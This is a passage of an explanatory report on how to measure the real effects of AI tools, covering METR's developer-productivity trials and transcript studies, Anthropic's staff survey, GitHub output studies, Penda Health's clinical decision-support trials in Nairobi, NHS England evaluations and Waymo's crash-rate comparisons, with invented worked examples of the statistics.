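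An invented example shows how withheld tasks affect the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six are routine and take 2 hours each by hand or 1.9 with AI. The other four suit an agent and take 5 hours each by hand or 1 with AI.

| Tasks submitted | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 32 | 15.4 | 52% |
| Six routine tasks and two others | 22 | 13.4 | 39% |
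| Six routine tasks only | 12 | 11.4 | 5% |

Randomisation works properly in every row, so a large enough trial would correctly measure the time saved on the submitted tasks. But in the last row, we would learn almost nothing from that measurement about this developer's work as a whole.

Some participants were also less likely to finish a task if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If the developer in the example submitted all ten tasks but abandoned the four long ones whenever she couldn't use AI, her finished tasks would average 2 hours without AI and 1.54 hours with it. The measured saving would be 23% instead of 52%. Adjusting for forecast difficulty, as METR did in the first trial, can reduce this second bias, but it can't correct for tasks that nobody submitted.

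Agents also made it difficult to measure how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and works on another task during the 50 minutes the agent runs. The first task took either ten minutes or an hour, depending on whether she counts the agent's running time. The interruptions may also make her other task take longer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends considering such interference between tasks when choosing what to randomise. METR could randomise developers instead of tasks, but it expects that even more people would then refuse to take part and that the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

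METR believes its estimates understate the true saving. This assumes that developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, and the first trial gave some reason to doubt their judgement. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's public data to check whether AI saved more time on tasks where developers expected it to save more. Tasks on which they had expected AI to save at least an hour took 12% less time with AI, compared with 5% for the others. This supports METR's interpretation only slightly, because TFD tried several cut-offs and deliberately chose one that made the difference large.

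TFD also made a rough correction for the missing data. It assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that their savings would have been near the top of the observed range, which raised the overall estimate from 6% to 20%. But the savings on the missing tasks could be well outside that range. The developer who withheld 20-hour jobs expected AI to cut the time they took by 90%.

The change from 19% slower to 18% faster among returning developers is a poor measure of how much the tools improved. Only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, the pay and tasks were different, and the two confidence intervals overlap. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but bases that largely on conversations with participants.

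### What METR used instead

METR listed several other approaches, including shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, questionnaires and records of how developers use AI. In 2026 it published results from two of them and explained why different measures of productivity should give different estimates.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives that explanation. Suppose an engineer takes an hour to write either a document or a pull request, and spends four hours a day on each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and she keeps dividing her day equally, so she produces four documents and eight pull requests a day. Her old output would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new output takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, a gain of 50%. If the value of her work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about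 5.7, a gain of 41%.

METR argues that the gain in value normally falls between the other two, provided people divide their time sensibly. The gap between those two widens as AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks", such as building an attractive dashboard that a project barely needs. Its trials measured time saved on tasks developers had chosen in advance, whereas transcripts of AI sessions show only the new mix of work.

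In the transcript study, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI grader estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce each session's successful output by hand. METR measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed a message. If the grader estimated six hours for a day's work and the person had been active in nine windows (an hour and a half), the time saving was fourfold. A window counted once even if the person was running several agents, which avoids some of the confusion in the earlier trial.

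The savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the largest saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while none of the others averaged more than about 1.5. METR treats the figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain because people use Claude Code where they expect it to help, and some of the work would not have happened without it. In one small sample, work that would not otherwise have happened made up 47% of the estimated hours. Time spent without AI also lowers the overall gain. For example, a fourfold saving for half the day and none for the other half averages 2.5 times.

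METR compared the grader's estimates with 34 human estimates. The grader's were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually higher. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 10-fold gain from a 100-fold gain, but not a 1.5-fold gain from a 2-fold gain. The human estimates were also guesses about how long work would have taken without AI, which is close to the judgement that developers got wrong in the first trial, so the grader and the humans could share an error that this comparison would not detect. Epoch AI, a research group, applied a version of the method to pull requests for OpenAI's Codex, and likewise warned that it overstates productivity gains.

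METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately about speed and about the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the gain in value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. Half regularly used Claude Code, which had faults that spring.

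METR had expected the difference between speed and value, but both reported gains may be exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

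### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

Anthropic (2025), the developer of Claude, combined similar methods to study its own staff. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and used software to analyse 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier.

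The transcripts showed that people were handing over larger pieces of work. The longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, and human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. This supports what staff said about delegation, but longer unattended runs do not show that anyone finished sooner. Anthropic's sample of transcripts also showed the mix of tasks but not the total amount of work.

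Most people surveyed reported spending less time on tasks when they used Claude, but some reported spending much more. The interviews and comments helped to explain why. Some of the people who spent more time were cleaning up Claude's code or trying to understand it, while others were testing more thoroughly or persisting with problems they would once have abandoned. A timing study would record all of them as slower. Interviewees also worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work, which would not have shown up in any measure of output.

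Anthropic considers the 50% estimate roughly consistent with a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day after its engineering teams adopted Claude Code. The rise is weak corroboration because pull requests can become smaller or less important, other things at the company may have changed, and staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. The *Claude at Work Survey* was also not anonymous, since its first item is the respondent's name, and these employees were rating their employer's product.

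In response to METR's first trial, Anthropic pointed out that its engineers tend not to give Claude the kinds of task on which METR's developers had struggled. It suggested that its engineers had learned to delegate strategically, which METR's study had not accounted for. But METR's developers were free to work without AI on any task, and they still lost time because they misjudged when it would help. Anthropic's engineers may well judge better, since they have more practice, but a survey of their own opinions cannot establish that.

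By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the effect on research output, although some colleagues disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. Kwa's simplest model assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that output is proportional to the square root of code times the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher about 2.8 (√8) times as productive, even if AI helps with nothing else.

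Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. If AI-written code uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a figure loosely based on METR's first trial, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times and the simple model gives 2.1. The estimate falls further if people write a lot of barely useful code. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time to best advance their research, though they might also code more because it has become more fun.

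In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. This could be consistent with Kwa's estimate, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI coding tools do not supply.

### More code, but few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of finished software, gives more reason to be careful with counts of code. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and examined autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who was similarly active on the same date a year earlier. This avoided comparing adopters with people who were also using AI without the researchers knowing.

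The table shows weekly output after developers adopted all three kinds of tool, compared with what it would have been without them.

| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project, which would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two coding tools without AI and found very small effects, so this timing probably accounts for little of the increase. The estimate for releases is less representative than the one for commits, because it leaves out developers who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, and they made up most of the sample.

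Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. AI can write code quickly, but people still have to review it, fit it together and decide what to release. In their model, if the output of one stage rises by a factor *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

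Here *θ* represents how much the next stage depends on the earlier one, and *σ* how easily extra output from the earlier stage can replace human effort. The researchers estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, then 2.8 times as much input raises the next stage's output by only 24%, and unlimited input by only 26%. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers expect better AI to ease these bottlenecks.

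Kwa considers values of *σ* below 0.5 implausible at Anthropic, because they would imply that AI had made coding more than 23 times faster. Demirer and colleagues' data suggest that extra code is a poorer substitute for human work than Kwa assumes, although the two models divide work differently, so their values of *σ* are not directly comparable.

Bottlenecks may be only part of the explanation. If AI also makes code wordier and divides work into smaller commits, then lines and commits will grow faster than useful work even if nothing delays its release. There was some sign of this in METR's first trial, where developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed. Weekly commits would also rise if people enjoyed coding more and worked longer hours. METR's trials measured time per task, so they would not have counted this as a gain. But counting releases could miss progress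 if each release now contains more improvements.

Demirer and colleagues therefore measured use of the new software by ratings or downloads in four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data do not show which, and they exclude software that companies write for internal use, such as the small tools and dashboards that Anthropic's engineers described.

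## A diagnostic assistant in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult is a program that checks clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Better medical notes do not guarantee healthier patients, and researchers have studied the program's effects on both. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) found fewer errors in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. A later randomised trial also found better notes, but no clear benefit to patients.

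### What the tool did during a visit

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. The officer types the patient's complaint, history, test orders, diagnosis and prescriptions into an electronic record. Each time the officer completed a field and moved on, AI Consult sent the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions that summarised Kenyan guidelines and gave examples of minor and serious problems.

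The model returned a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green meant no concern and appeared as a tick. Yellow appeared as a bell, which the officer could ignore. Red opened a pop-up. The officer had to acknowledge it before continuing but could still keep the original decision. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to cancel an unnecessary antibiotic.

Penda had first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable taking it back. Penda also had to relax the rule for incomplete histories, because it produced so many red alerts.

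### The study of nearly 40,000 visits

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of the officers, chosen at random, in each of 15 clinics. The study compared visits to 57 officers who had the tool with visits to 49 who did not. The tool also ran for the second group with its alerts hidden, so the researchers knew which alerts those officers would have received.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know which officers had the tool or that the study was about AI. They scored history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table covers the main study period, which began on 1 March. Its error rates are approximate because they were calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits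 needed to avert one error.

| Category | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The raters found a treatment error in about half of the visits even when clinicians had the tool. They often disagreed with each other about individual records, as the graders of ChatGPT's replies to deluded users had.

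Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits but got answers for fewer than 40% of visits. Among the patients it reached, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines, in the raters' view, were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, against 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones), perhaps because they were pleased to get the medicines.

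Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and one patient died in each group. In both cases GPT-4o had produced red alerts. The first patient's clinician was in the group that could not see them. The second death came early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

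### What observation and coaching added

Penda tracked the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red at its last check. At the start, this "left in red" rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Since one group never saw its alerts, showing them to the other group had made almost no difference.

Penda's staff watched clinicians in every clinic to find out what was going wrong. They found that the tool had become slow with many people using it at once, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some officers were also writing their notes late, when the patient might already have collected the medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. It also appointed respected colleagues as champions and told each officer with the tool how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'.

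The rate then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Officers with the tool also began to avoid triggering alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed between 45% and 50%.

Most of the physicians' ratings moved the same way. During the first month, before the coaching, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3% (interval from a 3.0% increase to an 11.1% reduction) and diagnostic errors by 6.4% (from a 5.6% increase to a 17.1% reduction). Korom and colleagues describe the later effect as significantly greater, which is too strong, because the two periods differ by only about 1.8 standard errors for treatment and 1.3 for diagnosis if we treat them as independent. For investigations, the reduction in errors was slightly larger in the first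 month.

The alerts are therefore better evidence than the ratings that the support mattered. But they have a weakness too, because Penda was coaching officers to lower a number that the tool produced, and officers could lower it just by changing what they typed. Still, the alert colours were related to the quality of diagnosis. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final diagnosis check was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. They found no such pattern for investigations.

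The study compared officers who had the tool, coaching and a ranking with officers who had none of these, so the 16% and 13% reductions are the combined effect of all three. A clinic that only switched on the software would probably get results closer to those of the first month. To separate the effects, Penda could have coached some officers who didn't have the tool, using the alerts it had recorded for them but not shown them.

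The survey of clinicians was more useful for finding faults than for judging whether the tool worked. All 36 respondents who had the tool, out of 57 officers, said it improved care, and 75% said it did so substantially. But they complained that its advice changed partway through a visit and that it recommended drugs they could not get. One received red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

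Interviews had already helped explain how staff used the tool's first version, which ran only when a clinician pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found from the logs that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. In interviews, staff said they often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. A clinician who is confident but wrong may not press the button, which is a good reason to run the check automatically, as the second version did.

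### Notes that the tool may have changed

The biggest weakness of the first study is that the physicians judged care from notes, and the tool encouraged officers to write more. By the end, the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A rater who reads only the note cannot tell whether the officer failed to ask a question or asked it and did not record the answer.

Suppose officers ask the right questions in 85 of every 100 visits, with or without the tool. Without it, they write down enough to satisfy a rater in 72 visits, and with it they do so in 81. The rater would see history-taking errors fall from 28 to 19 per 100, as in the study, even though officers asked patients no more questions than before. The study's largest reduction was in history-taking, where this problem is most serious. Better notes alone would have less effect on prescribing ratings, because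 the order itself records what the officer did, but raters still relied on the notes to judge whether a medicine was appropriate.

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. In the models' ratings, treatment errors fell by 21.5% and 19.1%, more than in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because officers wrote their notes with a language model checking them. The OpenAI models may have given better ratings to the kind of notes that AI Consult also rated well, so their agreement with the physicians adds little evidence that errors fell.

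Abaluck, Pless and colleagues studied the problem directly in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), using a different tool at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers saw each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after receiving AI feedback. A physician then examined the same patient and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Other physicians rated some of the plans from the notes alone.

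The physicians who only read notes preferred the revised plans, but those who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to order more tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative. It did not significantly increase the number of cases they would have detected. The workers overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients.

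These results may not apply to Penda, because the Nigerian workers would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. But they show that reading the notes and examining the patient can lead to different conclusions about the same care. The Nairobi ratings therefore cannot establish how much of the improvement reached the patients.

### OpenAI's role and the changing tool

OpenAI supplied the model, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Blinding the raters made it harder for anyone to favour the tool. The researchers also published their analysis code, but privacy rules kept them from releasing the patient data. OpenAI and Penda still had an interest in which results received attention. The paper's abstract reports the error reductions and the enthusiastic survey responses but omits the patient outcomes.

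The reviews of the first version show how much the choice of reviewer can matter. Penda's own team checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice, though one case had too little information to assess. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 of those cases, the clinician appeared to have adopted at least part of the advice. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

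If 7.8% were the true rate by Penda's standards, its team would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding no harmful advice in 99 cases. So the two teams probably judged harm differently or reviewed different kinds of advice. The physician panel looked only at the tool's longest type of response.

Neither review applies directly to the second version, which had new instructions and appeared at different points in the visit. Penda also kept adjusting the instructions and alert thresholds during the first month of the 2025 study. Korom and colleagues left that month out of their main results, so it is clearer which version they tested. The improvement after February could be partly due to better instructions and faster software, as well as coaching.

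### The later randomised trial

In June 2026 Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial that focused on patient outcomes. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

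The trial started on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned the patients without knowing which group they were in, and lost touch with about 1%. Kenyan family physicians then decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

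Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The trial did not show that patients benefited, though a modest benefit is still possible.

It may seem odd that the AI group had more failures but a lower adjusted risk. This can happen when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics, as in this invented example:

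| | With the tool: patients | With the tool: failures | Without it: patients | Without it: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 3,000 | 90 (3.0%) | 1,600 | 64 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1,600 | 12 (0.75%) | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 4,600 | 102 (2.2%) | 4,600 | 94 (2.0%) |

In the example, the tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the AI group has a higher failure rate overall because more of its patients are at the riskier clinic. The real groups were also uneven. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, and another contributed 90 and 585. The estimated benefit depends heavily on the adjustment, which is another reason to be cautious about the estimate.

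The trial confirmed that the tool led to better-rated notes. Across 2,000 visits, the physicians rated the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes more highly in the AI group, with odds of a better rating around 70% higher. But more specific checks found no clear difference in antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs, or the care of hypertension and malnutrition. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) claims in its headline that decisions improved, but the ratings can't support a claim that strong.

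The trial does not refute the first study either. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If the first study's 13% reduction in treatment errors had led to an equal reduction in failures, the rate would have fallen only to about 1.7%. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, physicians judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate or mostly so, but officers followed it fully in only about 20% of cases. Many officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult before the trial, and anything they had learned from it would have reduced the difference between the groups.

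An average can also hide rare but important successes. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer named Njeri who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. One such case hardly changes a failure rate that mostly reflects fevers and coughs. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

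It is also unclear which model the trial tested. Agweyu and colleagues identify it as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began in April, so either the model changed during the trial or the date is wrong.

### NHS England's 13 evaluations

Penda could assign the tool at random because it controlled all the clinics and the software. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), evaluators had to persuade separate hospitals to take part. NHS England reviewed 13 evaluations from the AI in Health and Care Award, a programme of more than £100 million that ran from 2020 to 2024. The products included software to read scans, predict missed appointments and sort requests to see a doctor.

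Evaluators planned only two of the 13 as randomised trials. The others were quasi-experiments, which compare groups or periods without assigning anyone at random. Most compared results before and after a hospital introduced the AI. Some hospitals already had the technology, and others did not want to wait for a trial. NHS England also argues that quasi-experiments suit AI because they let suppliers retrain a model or redesign its interface during the study.

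It recommends combining these comparisons with interviews and observation, because hospitals used the same product differently. One product for stroke care analysed brain scans and let doctors view them remotely. Either feature could have changed treatment times, so the evaluators asked clinicians which parts had helped.

The argument about updates is weaker than the practical arguments. If a supplier changes its product during a randomised trial, both groups still cover the same period, and the difference between them estimates the average effect of the versions used. In a before-and-after study, the effect of the update is mixed up with the effects of everything else that changed over time. The award programme had also made randomisation harder by commissioning evaluators only after suppliers had settled their deployment plans.

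The stroke evaluation's interim results showed a rise in thrombectomies, procedures to remove a blood clot from the brain. Without randomisation, the evaluators could not tell whether the AI had caused the rise or it was part of a national trend. They planned to compare the hospitals with similar ones that did not have the AI. Suppose the share of patients who have the procedure rises from 4% to 6% at hospitals with the AI and from 4% to 5.5% at the others. The AI's estimated effect would be two percentage points in a simple before-and-after comparison, but only half a point in the matched comparison. The half-point estimate assumes that, without the AI, both groups of hospitals would have changed by the same amount.

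NHS England advises allowing several months for staff to learn a system and for engineers to adjust it before measuring its effect. Hospitals can run the AI alongside their usual process during this time and record its advice without acting on it, much as Penda did with its silent alerts. Waiting avoids underestimating the effect of an established system, but it leaves out the cost and disruption of introducing it.

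These lessons are mostly about planning, because only four of the 13 evaluations had interim results at the time of the review in 2022 and 2023. One project had already shown why evaluators need to check early whether anyone is using the product. Its evaluators planned to compare four hospitals that had AI for chest scans with four that did not, but they recruited only two, and the clinicians there were not using the AI's results to treat patients. The evaluators instead compared the AI's output with past clinical assessments and asked 60 clinicians how they would use it. This allowed them to study the AI's accuracy but not whether it changed anyone's care.

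## Driverless cars judged by crash records, mileage and incidents

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. No randomised trial compares its software with human drivers, so researchers judge its safety by comparing its crashes per mile with those of people driving in the same places. Waymo's crash rate is much lower. But the crash records did not show that some of its cars were driving past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes.

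### From crash reports to a crash rate

Companies file crash reports under an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, first issued in 2021. They must report a crash if their automated driving system was running within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused an injury or certain kinds of damage. NHTSA collects these reports to find safety defects, according to its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Companies do not have to report how far their cars drive, and NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it has not adjusted the counts for distance.

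Crash counts without mileage can be very misleading. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. But the newspaper's analysis of federal data also found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

Part of that fall could come from a change in the rules. Since 16 June 2025, companies have not had to report a crash if another vehicle hit theirs, nobody was hurt and the damage was probably no more than $1,000. They must still report equally minor crashes in which their own car hit something. No human crash data follow such a rule, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its overall crash rate with the human rate. The change should not affect comparisons of injury crashes, which companies must still report.

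Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing its crashes by its driverless mileage, which it publishes voluntarily. It builds the human rate from police records and traffic data for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because people crash more often in dense areas. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them go unreported to the police.

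Suppose a company's cars drive 5 million miles, 80% of them in a city centre and 20% in the suburbs. Police records show that human drivers have 3.2 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 0.8 in the suburbs. Weighted by the company's mileage, the human rate is 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 2.72. If police hear about only 68% of injury crashes, the true rate is 2.72 / 0.68 = 4 per million miles, so human drivers would have had about 20 injury crashes over the same distance.

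The crash rates for Waymo and for human drivers both have to count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with a human rate of crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

If the company's cars had 10 crashes where human drivers would have had 20, the ratio is 0.5, but the low count might be luck. Statisticians usually model such counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Ten or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true average were 4.8, and ten or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were 18.4. Dividing both averages by 20 gives a 95% interval for the ratio of 0.24 to 0.92. The whole interval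 is below 1, so this would be fairly good evidence that the cars crash less than human drivers do.

### Waymo's results

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table gives the results as crashes per million miles. The intervals are Poisson intervals based on crash counts inferred from Waymo's figures.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
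|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo had about 183 crashes that caused an injury of any kind, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes, but not for errors in the human rate. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% correction is a national estimate and that reporting may differ between cities. Without any correction, the reduction would be about 74%, which changes the exact figure but not the conclusion.

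The airbag result is a useful check because it includes no correction for unreported crashes. It also avoids a problem with injury counts, which may be lower for Waymo because its cars have no driver to injure and sometimes no passengers. Airbags in a Waymo car deploy whether or not anybody is inside.

The percentages are harder to compare between cities. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities were similar, at 0.67 and 0.86, but the human rates were 6.71 and 2.49. Most of the difference between the two reductions therefore comes from how often people crash where Waymo drives, and the combined figure depends on how Waymo divides its mileage between cities.

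Critics can also object that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In an insurance study that Waymo describes, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, so these data cannot show whether Waymo is safer than they are. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, and it has not driven far enough to report deaths separately. Quartz notes that the cars in these data drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance.

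### An outside check that relied on reading

Waymo raises the human crash rate to include crashes that people do not report. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, instead removed the automated-vehicle crashes that people would not have reported (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

The researchers started with the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates and events such as crashes on private land left 736 crashes. They read the written account of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. A crash that set off an airbag counted, but one where somebody complained of pain and then left the scene did not. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard.

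Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of the crashes counted, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. For injury crashes alone, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 81%. This is very close to Waymo's own figure, although IIHS and Waymo handled under-reporting in opposite ways.

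The agreement is good evidence that Waymo did not get its result by choosing a convenient method. It is less useful as a check on the raw data, because both teams relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. Teoh and Kidd had also helped Waymo researchers write the guidelines that Waymo follows in these comparisons. Hiding injury crashes would be risky for Waymo, since NHTSA can investigate and the people in the other car may complain.

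The two analyses look less alike in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in crashes of all severities. According to Waymo's release notes, California's police records miss many crashes that damage only property, which makes human drivers look better than they are. This could explain only part of the difference, because Los Angeles is also in California and the reduction there was 71%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. That result made headlines but means almost nothing, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at the study's average rate.

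Teoh and colleagues consider their method unsustainable because nobody can keep reading every crash account as fleets grow. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked the agency to make companies report their monthly mileage by location and to keep one up-to-date record per crash. Teoh and colleagues found that Cruise had 50 crashes serious enough to count and Zoox had 10, but neither company had published its mileage, so nobody can tell from these data how safe their cars were.

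### Combining software versions

Waymo updates its software often, but its headline figure covers every driverless mile it has recorded. Suppose the 10 crashes in the earlier example were split evenly between two versions of the software, and human drivers would have had 10 crashes over the distance each version drove. The ratio for each version is still 0.5, but the interval widens to 0.16 to 1.17. Because that range includes 1, the data don't show a clear benefit for either version, although the combined data do.

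Pooling gains that precision but hides any difference between the versions. If the old version had 2 crashes and the new one had 8, the pooled ratio would still be 0.5, which describes neither version. Separating them would not settle whether they differ in safety, because two equally safe versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

Waymo says that pooling miles across software versions makes its estimates more precise, and that recent miles dominate the total because its fleet has grown so much. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's average effect so far, but that average may not reflect the safety of the current version, which is the one passengers ride in. Waymo relies on separate tests before each release to decide whether a new version is safe enough.

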